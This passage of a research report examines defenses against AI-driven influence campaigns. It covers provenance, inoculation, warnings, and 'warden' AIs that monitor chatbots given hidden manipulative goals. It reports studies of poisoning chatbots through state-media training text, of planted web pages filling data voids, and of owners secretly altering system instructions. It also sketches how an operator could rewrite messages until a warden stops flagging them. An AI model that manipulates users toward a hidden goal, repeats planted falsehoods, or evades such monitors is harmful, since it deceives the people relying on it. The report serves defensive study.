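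| Evidence that Full Fact used | Cases (of 112) |
|---|---|
| Visible or audible glitches, such as a soldier with three hands | 68 |
| Details that conflicted with known facts | 63 |
| No credible confirmation where one would expect it | 60 |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
| Watermarks or written labels | 36 |
| Testimony from the person or organisation concerned | 32 |

The cases are not a random sample, and Full Fact was unequivocal about AI involvement in only 33 of them. At least some of the content probably came from people trying to make money rather than from states, so a careful operator might leave fewer traces. In these cases, fact-checkers mostly relied on ordinary investigation, with a watermark as strong confirmation when they could find one. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues add that the public does not widely understand or use provenance tools, which limits the tools' coverage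 for now.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how it could work at the International Criminal Court. A commander recorded giving an unlawful order might say that someone cloned their voice, and the objection could help the defence even if the judges rejected it.

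*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that fabricated news persuades few people. If so, the main damage could come from people feeling free to ignore genuine evidence, rather than from people believing fakes.

Credentials help more with rebutting false claims that a real recording is fake than with most other tasks. A politician can hardly dismiss a recording as AI-generated if a secure device signed it at the moment of capture, but can still say it is out of context. Young and colleagues regard a digital signature on the original file as the only trustworthy protection against false claims of fakery.

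Signing some recordings makes the rest easier to deny. Suppose 1,000 damaging recordings are in circulation, 950 genuine and 50 fake, and none is signed. With nothing else to go on, a listener should put the chance that any one of them is fake at 5%. Now suppose secure devices sign 80% of the genuine ones. The signatures protect those 760 from the charge of fabrication, but 190 genuine recordings remain unsigned alongside the 50 fakes, so the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises to 21%. If devices sign 95% of the genuine recordings, it rises to just over half. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this greater suspicion of unsigned recordings as the way provenance is supposed to work, because it gives people a reason to sign.

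Public distrust of unsigned video would hurt people who cannot practically or safely sign theirs. A witness to an atrocity may have an old phone or no internet connection, or may remove the credential because its details could help the authorities find whoever filmed the scene. The distrust would also benefit the governments most likely to deny such footage.

An operator can also turn the tools against genuine evidence. In one attack Young and colleagues describe, someone opens a real photograph in an AI editor and makes a trivial change, such as erasing a mark on a wall. The editor then adds a credential and a watermark that correctly record the use of AI. If a platform showed only "made or edited with AI", many readers would dismiss the whole picture. People have already used AI detector results this way, and Young and colleagues cite Mahsa Alimardani's account from Iran in *The Atlantic*.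 They recommend that viewing software show the original picture beside the edited one and highlight the area that changed, so that readers can see that the AI altered only the wall.

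## Warnings and assistants that help people resist persuasion

Many of the comments under the heating letter contain no claim for an AI checker to assess and no file for a provenance tool to examine. Defenses against persuasion might still help, because people can notice that someone is trying to influence them without knowing whether the letter is real.

### Forewarning and inoculation

When people realise that someone is trying to persuade them, they tend to argue back in their heads and think less of the source. Friestad and Wright described this reaction in their 1994 Persuasion Knowledge Model. A warning based on this model has to reveal the intent behind a message but doesn't have to show that the message is false. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to their users' bodily signals, cautions that disclosures change what people think of AI-generated content more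 readily than what they select or share.

Inoculation combines a warning with practice. William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, reasoning that people who had seen a weak version of an argument answered would be better at resisting the full-strength version. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the two parts of an inoculation as a forewarning and a refutation. The refutation can address one particular falsehood. In the heating case, the ministry could warn in December that forged letters about gas cuts may appear and explain how to recognise them, but somebody would have to guess the contractor's plan in time.

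Much recent work therefore teaches people about techniques that recur in many falsehoods, such as scapegoating or frightening language. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) give some support for this approach in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. In all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims, conspiracy theories tended to appear together with appeals to fear and with fabricated information. The claims covered all kinds of misinformation, not just that produced by states, but a lesson about this combination should be useful in many countries.

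### Inoculation in real feeds

The best-known field test showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users, according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). The videos came from *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), which used humorous, non-political examples to avoid making partisans defensive. When quizzed within a day, viewers were about 5–10% better than other users at recognising the technique they had learned about.

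In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain on Instagram. They showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about fearmongering, which used an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as the weakened example. One to ten days later, they polled users, asking them to identify the manipulation in another headline. About 60% of those who had watched the advertisement answered correctly, compared with 38% of a control group, and five months later the gap was still 22 points. The advertisement cost $8.25 for every thousand times it appeared.

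The poll was a weak test, though. Only about 1% of users responded, and the control group did worse than chance on its single question, which had two possible answers. The researchers could not fully randomise the groups, and they polled only viewers who had watched at least half the video. The gain for a typical user is probably well below 21 points. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) report that a campaign by Google and its partners reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 EU elections, and that the average improvement in YouTube's own surveys was 1.53%. When they tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over, they found small improvements in recognising manipulation and in what people said they would share.

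People scrolling a feed, unlike those taking a quiz, aren't told to look for manipulation. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated feed in which participants were asked to like and share posts as they normally would. Partway through, some watched an inoculation video about emotional manipulation. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts designed to test that one technique. The benefit disappeared when the feed contained real tweets or invented posts that used other tricks. People had apparently learned what the video taught but did not apply it unprompted.

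*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) looked for a change in users' behaviour on Twitter and found none. This result is weak evidence about the video's effect, because probably only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw it. The paper also cites earlier research in which the video's benefit faded within 48 hours, which is hard to reconcile with a benefit lasting five months on Instagram.

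Even a viewer who remembered the lesson might accept the heating letter. Its author copied the flat language of a ministry, so it contains no frightening words to notice. The lesson would help more with the angry comments.

### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

A warning shown just before a conversation doesn't rely on people remembering a lesson. The simplest kind labels a text as AI-generated, and it seems to have almost no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels naming the author as an AI or a human made no significant difference, although 94.6% of those who saw the labels believed them.

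Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that an AI label did not make a chatbot less persuasive in conversation either, but that showing people its instructions did. In their study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim. These participants argued back more and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

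The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Since August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure users know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require them to disclose what the system is meant to achieve.

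A covert operator would not publish its instructions anyway. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their views on a political subject, discussed it with a language model instructed to change those views, and then gave their views again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and 15 issues such as immigration and the minimum wage. Before the conversation, some participants read a short one-paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

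The warning cut the change in belief by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8 to 59.5). Without it, views moved about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the side the model argued. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the model would take, but this had no significant extra effect. A warning can therefore work even if the person writing it doesn't know what the operator wants.

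"About half" is a rough figure. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and then combined the percentages. When they combined the results in points instead, the warning reduced the shift by 2.06 points, which looks closer to a quarter of the 8.4-point shift. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so neither fraction is exact. The 8.4 points may also include some change that the model did not cause, because the model usually argued against a participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the calculated percentage.

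A warning's wording and setting probably matter too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards particular products, and disclosures modelled on those of existing online shops did not seem to be enough to protect them.

### A second AI in the conversation

A warden's warnings can be more specific than a general warning because it reads the conversation as it happens. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people, who each made four decisions after discussing them with an AI. In two, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal. In half the experiment's conditions, a warden followed the exchange and, when it detected manipulation, sent the participant a private note explaining the problem. It could not block or change the other AI's messages.

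The AI with a hidden goal got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

| Decision | Hidden goal | Fall in the AI's success with a warden | What the warden did to honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A worse fund with a high broker fee | 45 points | Sometimes treated sound advice about expected returns as manipulation |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points | Made users less willing to share a folder, though many offered specific files instead |
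| Choosing a plan to pitch to a board | The riskier plan | 38 points | Moved users towards the better choice |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not statistically significant) | Often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. This harm could outweigh the benefit, because most conversations are honest. The warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 in every 100 honest ones. If bad decisions caused by manipulation and by excessive caution are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. The real threshold may be lower, since some of the caution was harmless, as when users offered specific files instead of a folder. But people would still do better to switch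 a warden on when a stranger raises politics or money than to run it all day.

The warden in this experiment was a weaker model than the AI it was watching. Wachowiak and colleagues compared weaker and equally capable wardens in simulations of 14 decisions, with language models also playing the users. The persuader succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the persuader. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, was one of the two weaker wardens that best balanced protecting users with avoiding false alarms.

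Citizens will rarely have a model as strong as a state's, so if a warden had to be as strong as the persuader's model, people with cheap or private models would get little protection. These results suggest that the somewhat weaker personal AI Buterin proposes could be good enough. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how many people they would protect.

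The explanations also seem to matter. In another simulation, the persuader's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it could only signal a risk.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar monitor in longer conversations. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or favoured a particular product. For some, an animated dog beside the chat barked when the monitor detected a manipulative message. Participants who could dismiss these alerts followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for those with no monitor. Half of the group with no monitor chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, but 13% of the group with dismissible alerts did.

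Neither a briefing in advance nor alerts that required a written reply produced a statistically significant reduction, but with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one. The warning system also flagged harmless messages more often than it missed manipulative ones. The alerts changed people's choices without making them more likely to report manipulation, and 80% of participants never flagged a message. A quiz on recognising manipulation may therefore not predict well whether someone will resist it.

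A monitor has to recognise manipulation before it can warn about it. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by the US military's research agency, DARPA, measured how well AI models identify 23 persuasion techniques in artificially generated texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored above 0.90 at spotting appeals to fear, but several models scored below 0.20 on red herrings and on attacks on a person's reputation. Newer models would probably do better.

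Volkova and colleagues also used AI to "inoculate" the texts themselves, rather than readers, by having a model rewrite each one to remove its fallacies. Software then scored features such as sentiment and moral tone. No readers took part, so the results don't show whether the rewriting made anyone harder to persuade. Detecting a persuasion technique also doesn't establish that a text is deceptive. A detector could correctly report that the heating letter appeals to authority, but every genuine letter from the ministry does too.

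### From the laboratory to a state campaign

Participants in the chatbot experiments knew that they were talking to an AI. The contractor's accounts pretend to be people, so a reader who has just learned that chatbots can be instructed to persuade has no obvious reason to suspect an account that seems to belong to a neighbor. A label on suspected swarm accounts would tell readers that the account may also be an AI trying to persuade them, but readers would depend on platforms to add it.

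A warden has an advantage here because it can judge what a stranger writes without knowing whether the stranger is human. But most readers will never have a conversation for it to monitor, because they will only see a letter, a headline and a few comments as they scroll past. A browser tool could read those too, but the comments' wording wouldn't show that one contractor controls all the accounts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't show whether AI labels would help in feeds, where people may not otherwise know who or what produced a post.

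The persuaders in these experiments also could not adapt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr withheld from their chatbot which disclosure each participant had seen, which made the comparison fair but excluded the adjustments a determined operator would make. If many citizens used the same downloadable model as a warden, the operator could run a copy and rewrite its messages until the warden no longer flagged them. It could also have its accounts complain that these apps label everything as manipulation. Because the experiments did not include such countermeasures, their results probably overstate the protection that would remain after a few months of use.

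Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which repeated security warnings lost their effect, though more slowly when their appearance varied. Each of the chatbot experiments tested the defense in a single session.

In the earlier model's terms, these experiments support a tool effect of roughly 0.5 for a person knowingly talking to an AI. They give no comparable figure for posts by fake people in a feed. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' simulated feed, where inoculation barely changed people's behaviour once the posts were realistic.

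### The cost to honest persuasion

Chatbots can also change people's minds with accurate information, as Costello and colleagues showed with conspiracy theories. A warning that made people resist all AI output would weaken these corrections too. Suppose an AI checker normally removes half of the heating letter's effect. If a warning made readers give the checker's verdict half as much weight, its tool effect would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

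Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning has this side effect, and they leave honest persuasion to future work. They found no significant loss of trust in generative AI generally. Trust fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. This is reassuring, but people could trust AI as much as before and still resist a particular correction.

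Other results are more concerning because they suggest that people on guard against manipulation also reject some good advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. AI persuasion was then less successful in both ethical and unethical scenarios, although participants viewed the ethical recommendations more favourably. The 8.6-point loss with the warden is another sign of this problem.

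Inoculation researchers have had a similar argument for years. In the game *Bad News*, players play someone who spreads misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a reanalysis of five inoculation experiments, which found that the training made people more likely to call any post false but hardly improved their ability to tell true from false. The wider evidence is more favourable. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation reduced belief in false information and slightly increased belief in true information, though it had no clear effect on willingness to share falsehoods.

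Guo and colleagues tried to prevent excess suspicion by including in their lesson a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. Some of the 749 Americans in their experiment received the lesson, and all of them rated claims from 1 to 7. Belief in true claims was about 5.1 with or without the lesson. The lesson did not significantly improve people's judgment overall, but it widened the gap between their ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points when the subject was unfamiliar. That is encouraging for the first hours after the heating letter appears, when few readers know much about the ministry's gas contracts.

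People in this experiment did not become more cynical even without the reminder. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash received the lesson alone, it rated true claims as less believable and false ones no lower than before. With the reminder added, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower. A warden might need the same reminder.

Mandatory disclosure could also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage, because the contractor would ignore the rule. If the ministry used a chatbot to explain that the letter was forged, and had to state the chatbot's purpose, some people would resist the explanation. The effect might be smaller than in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where the disclosure also revealed an order to conceal the aim.

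## How operators and owners can corrupt AI checkers

A reader who asks a chatbot about the heating letter relies on people who may want to influence the answer. Operators can publish falsehoods for the chatbot to find, and the company that owns it can change how it responds, sometimes under pressure from a government. If either succeeds, the tool effect falls and may become negative.

### Two routes for planted falsehoods

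One way to corrupt an AI checker is through its training data, because a model may learn to repeat a claim that appears on enough of the web pages it was trained on. The best evidence concerns Chinese state media, which publish far more than any covert network. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of Chinese-language training text with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

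The researchers then further trained Llama 2, a small open model, on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model retrained on 64,000 articles called China a democracy. Training on other Chinese text also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less.

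Commercial models have a similar slant. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and judged the Chinese answers more favourable 75% of the time. Companies don't disclose exactly what they train on, so Waight and colleagues cannot prove that state media caused the difference. A model that generally favours a government also may not treat a particular forgery as genuine. To plant the heating letter this way, the contractor would have to wait for developers to train a new model and hope that it learned something from a few hundred pages among billions.

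Planting a page for a chatbot's search to find works much sooner. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 stories on subjects with little reliable coverage and published a web page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the stories. Of the 504 answers, 31% used or cited a planted page. Only about a quarter of those included any warning, so roughly 22% of all answers passed on invented material without one.

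Planted pages were most likely to appear in answers when their stories were tied to breaking news, and least likely when the question was a loaded one about a conspiracy. They appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 34% of answers to enthusiastic ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The type of site mattered much more than the tone of the question. Pages on a long-established site appeared in 56% of answers, while those on the most obscure new sites never appeared.

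The questions in this experiment used the planted stories' own terms and were about subjects on which a chatbot could find almost no other material. Most questions aren't like that, but questions asked about the heating letter in its first hours would be. Suppose a chatbot's good answers halve the letter's effect and its bad ones increase it by half. If 22% of the answers are bad and the rest are good, the tool effect falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. It reaches zero only when half of the answers are bad.

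Planted pages are also easier to deal with than corrupted training data. A search engine can drop the page, or the ministry can publish a denial, and the next answer may be correct. When NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. A falsehood learned in training stays until developers retrain or replace the model. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular texts without making the model worse. Newer evidence from search results can partly compensate. Training data can also help defenders. NPR cites research that found models answered much better once their training data included fact-checks of a claim.

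### The dispute over the Pravda network

The operation most often accused of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a set of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites write almost nothing themselves and mostly republish Russian state media, officials and friendly influencers. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Such low traffic could mean that the intended audience is machines or that the network is unsuccessful.

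In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear response in the rest. In a June 2024 audit, chatbots repeated false stories from a different Russian network of 167 websites at almost the same rate, 32%. They treated sites such as the "Boston Times" as real local newspapers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

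*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures a month after the Pravda audit. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others treated the claim with some caution, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports.

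The choice of questions explains part of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about stories from the Pravda network, and two-thirds of its prompts either assumed that the story was true or tried to provoke the chatbot into repeating it, according to Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*. This opinion article also complains that NewsGuard counted answers urging caution as disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of question:

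- five came from NewsGuard's audit;
- five concerned obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia;
- three concerned broad claims that major media had already debunked.

The broad claims produced no citations of Pravda sites, NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and the obscure ones produced 20. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when they can find nothing better, and that the main problem is therefore data voids rather than successful grooming.

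However, the questions cannot explain the whole difference. NewsGuard's five questions accounted for 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had been among those 160, the rate for these questions would have been only 13%. These five questions may have been unusually easy, or the companies may have corrected their chatbots after NewsGuard's widely reported audit. The two teams also judged answers differently.

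The data-void and grooming explanations can both be true, because an operator can find a void and fill it, or create one by inventing a person or term that nobody has written about. Lawfare gives the example of a false story about a nonexistent Danish F-16 pilot. Alyukov and colleagues' results count against the idea that the volume of Pravda articles has corrupted chatbots in general, but they are compatible with a network that publishes millions of articles and occasionally has the only page on an obscure subject. Guerra and colleagues found that a single page can be enough.

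### Later tests and other languages

NewsGuard's later audits covered false claims in the news generally, so they do not show whether the Pravda network's influence has grown. The rise in false answers from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025 is also less bad than it looks. Over that year, chatbots went from declining 31% of the questions to declining none, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). If the remaining answers were all debunks, debunks rose too, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to companies making chatbots answer more questions and letting them search the web.

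*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 18% of the answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. State-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to requests for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view. Guerra and colleagues found that a sceptical tone had little effect, so asking for one side's evidence may matter more than sounding doubtful.

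In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of five companies' models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group set up by the founder of Russia's Wagner mercenary force. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers treated the group's material in a way that could serve propaganda, and 52% rejected or debunked its claims. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. An OpenAI model cited the group's article as evidence for one of the claims, that Ukraine put soldiers' corpses in meat products. OpenAI replied that it had offered that model only to developers and had since retired it.

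*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo by the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gives a much higher estimate. It found that leading AI platforms cited propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. But it counted any propaganda "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries", a far wider category than covert Russian websites.

| Test | What the testers asked about | What they counted | Result |
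|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories, often in leading or provocative terms | Answers that repeated the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 Kremlin-linked claims, some obscure and some well known | Answers that supported the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | The war in Ukraine, in neutral and slanted terms | Answers that cited Russian state-linked sources | 18% |
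| FDD, March 2026 | International conflicts | Answers that cited propaganda aligned with US adversaries | Most |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Answers that could serve propaganda | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state-backed falsehoods, half the time assuming they were true | Answers that failed to debunk the story fully | About a quarter |

These figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter planted material, because the testers chose topics where it was likely to appear.

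A chatbot's reliability can depend heavily on the language used. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited chatbots in seven languages and found that they gave a false answer or none more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. Maristany de las Casas found little difference among English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, which all have plenty of independent news.

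For smaller languages, the most useful evidence comes from Waight and colleagues, who compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, reran the tests on newer models and found a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and this slant. The newer models could also complete a larger number of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, partly because they memorise more text of all kinds. These findings mainly concern governments that control their own country's press. A foreign contractor lacks that control, but in a small language it has fewer reliable pages to compete with.

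### Source checks, blocklists and refusals

Security software for AI agents mostly looks for hidden commands in web pages, such as an instruction to send money. A page that only makes false claims contains no command to detect. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) therefore proposes that agents fact-check what they read before they use it. An agent would first decide which claims are worth checking, then search for other evidence, look into who published the page, weigh the results and explain its decision to the user.

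Schlichtkrull tested part of this idea on 19 models with 60 invented cases of misleading documents, on subjects including politics, health and charity. The models had to decide whether to include each document in a summary for a user.

| What the model received | Misleading documents it passed on (average) |
|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% |
| The document and a sentence refuting it | 39% |
| The document and a warning about its source | 15% |
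| All three | 5% |

Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings, so the models did not have to find them. In practice an agent would often fail to find them, and according to the paper, the best fact-checking systems got only 60–65% of real-world claims right. The extra searches also take time and cost money. But the success of the source warnings is encouraging for breaking news. In the heating letter's first hour, no refutation exists, but an agent could find that the *Harbour Courier* is ten weeks old and that its staff page lists people who appear nowhere else.

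Lists of known propaganda sites offer an easier way to warn about sources. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies block or label Russian state-linked sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports removing listed disinformation sites from the training data. It also reports filtering Russian-language text by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view, so even ordinary Russian websites give a one-sided picture.

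Propaganda often appears on sites that no blocklist would include. *SWARM* (2026), a study of search results in several languages, found 251 pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives but were missing from a blocklist, and 69% of them were on the sites of mainstream media, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from known government or news sites. ChatGPT cited an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted. Blocking RT's own address would be easy but would not have prevented this.

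A language model can read each page instead of relying on its address, but it also makes mistakes. In the *SWARM* tests, the small model GPT-5-nano wrongly flagged pages as propaganda more often than it missed propaganda, because it tended to treat any page that discussed a propaganda claim as supporting it. A checker with this fault could discard an article that debunks the claim.

Refusing to answer is simpler still. Gemini sometimes declined slanted questions about Ukraine and so avoided citing propaganda in those cases. But a refusal doesn't help the many readers who ask about something true. A specific answer, such as "only one new website reports this", would be more useful and no less safe.

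### Owners and governments

An operator has to plant a page for each story, but a chatbot's owner can influence every answer at once by changing its instructions. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it started publishing them.

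People noticed both changes because the results were so odd. A quieter change would be harder to detect, and experiments by He and colleagues suggest that most users would follow the slanted verdicts. Publishing a chatbot's instructions makes this kind of change easier to spot, if the published version is the one in use, but it doesn't reveal a slant that comes from training.

Chinese law gives the state influence over AI companies by requiring public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Messing compared nine recent models and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Asking in English therefore does not avoid the slant in DeepSeek, though it partly does in some Western models.

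These models have many users outside China. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025. Companies such as DeepSeek also let anyone download their models, so developers abroad can build them into their own products, and a reader may not know which model is answering. For most questions, such as one about an invented ministry's heating policy, this probably makes little difference because the Chinese state has no obvious interest in the answer. It does have an interest in answers about Taiwan's president or Sanae Takaichi.

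Russia has similar influence over its own companies. According to Euronews (2026), the research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims and found that Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, censored itself. But American ownership doesn't guarantee better sources. ChatGPT cited more Russian state-linked sources than DeepSeek did in Maristany de las Casas's test.

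### Whether competing checkers expose one another

Defenders of AI checkers can reply that no single owner controls them all. If Grok slants an answer, a reader can ask Claude or Gemini, and journalists can publish the differences. This is a good argument when owners have different interests, because a chatbot that defended Musk or the Chinese Communist Party would stand out beside its competitors. Messing's comparison exposed DeepSeek this way.

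Competition works less well against operators, because the checkers share many of their sources. Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the three chatbots they tested, and all five models in the Demos study cited the fake human rights group favourably at least once. Three chatbots that agree about the heating letter might all have relied on the *Harbour Courier*. Training data causes the same problem. Every recent model Messing tested was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, so comparing several models in Chinese could miss the slant. Comparing one model's answers in the two languages would reveal more.

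When checkers disagree, readers learn that at least one is wrong, but not which, and they may pick the verdict they prefer. Someone who barely has time to check a post once is also unlikely to run it through three checkers. Most people would be better served if researchers regularly compared the checkers for them, in many languages and with published questions. NewsGuard repeated its audit of 11 chatbots in May 2026, but outsiders cannot properly assess such audits unless they can see the questions and how the auditors scored the answers.

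Governments can also restrict access to competing chatbots. China blocks the main American ones, so a reader there who doubts a domestic model's answer cannot easily ask a foreign one.

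## Who uses the tools and how much protection results

Even an accurate, uncorrupted checker protects only the people who consult it, so its effect on an operation as a whole depends on coverage. Surveys don't measure coverage directly, but they show how many people use these tools and what for, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### Who asks a chatbot about the news

Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 51% of adults across six countries used a chatbot every week in 2026. The share who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 38% in 2026.

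Far fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people used them for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news. These figures come from the institute's annual digital news survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults got news from chatbots.

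| Group | Share using chatbots for news weekly |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% |
| Youngest age group | 17% |
| Oldest age group | 5% |
| "News lovers", the most intensive news users | 18% |
| People who get news once a day | 7% |
| People extremely interested in news | 19% |
| People not very interested in news | 7% |
| People on the far left | 16% |
| People on the far right | 15% |

Most people who use chatbots for news already follow it closely. This also helps explain the high figures at the political extremes, where people tend to be more interested in news.

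Chatbots are therefore least likely to reach older people and those who pay little attention to news. Many of these people don't check claims in other ways either. When the Reuters Institute asked people in 2025 where they would check something they suspected was false, only 9% named an AI chatbot, while 14% named social media and 38% a news source they trusted, according to Press Gazette. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* adds that 13% didn't know where they would look. Among people who couldn't say where they stood politically, a fifth of the sample, that figure was 29%. Some of them may be the undecided voters an operator most wants to influence. People with little formal education were also more likely not to know, and those who named a source were more likely to name only one.

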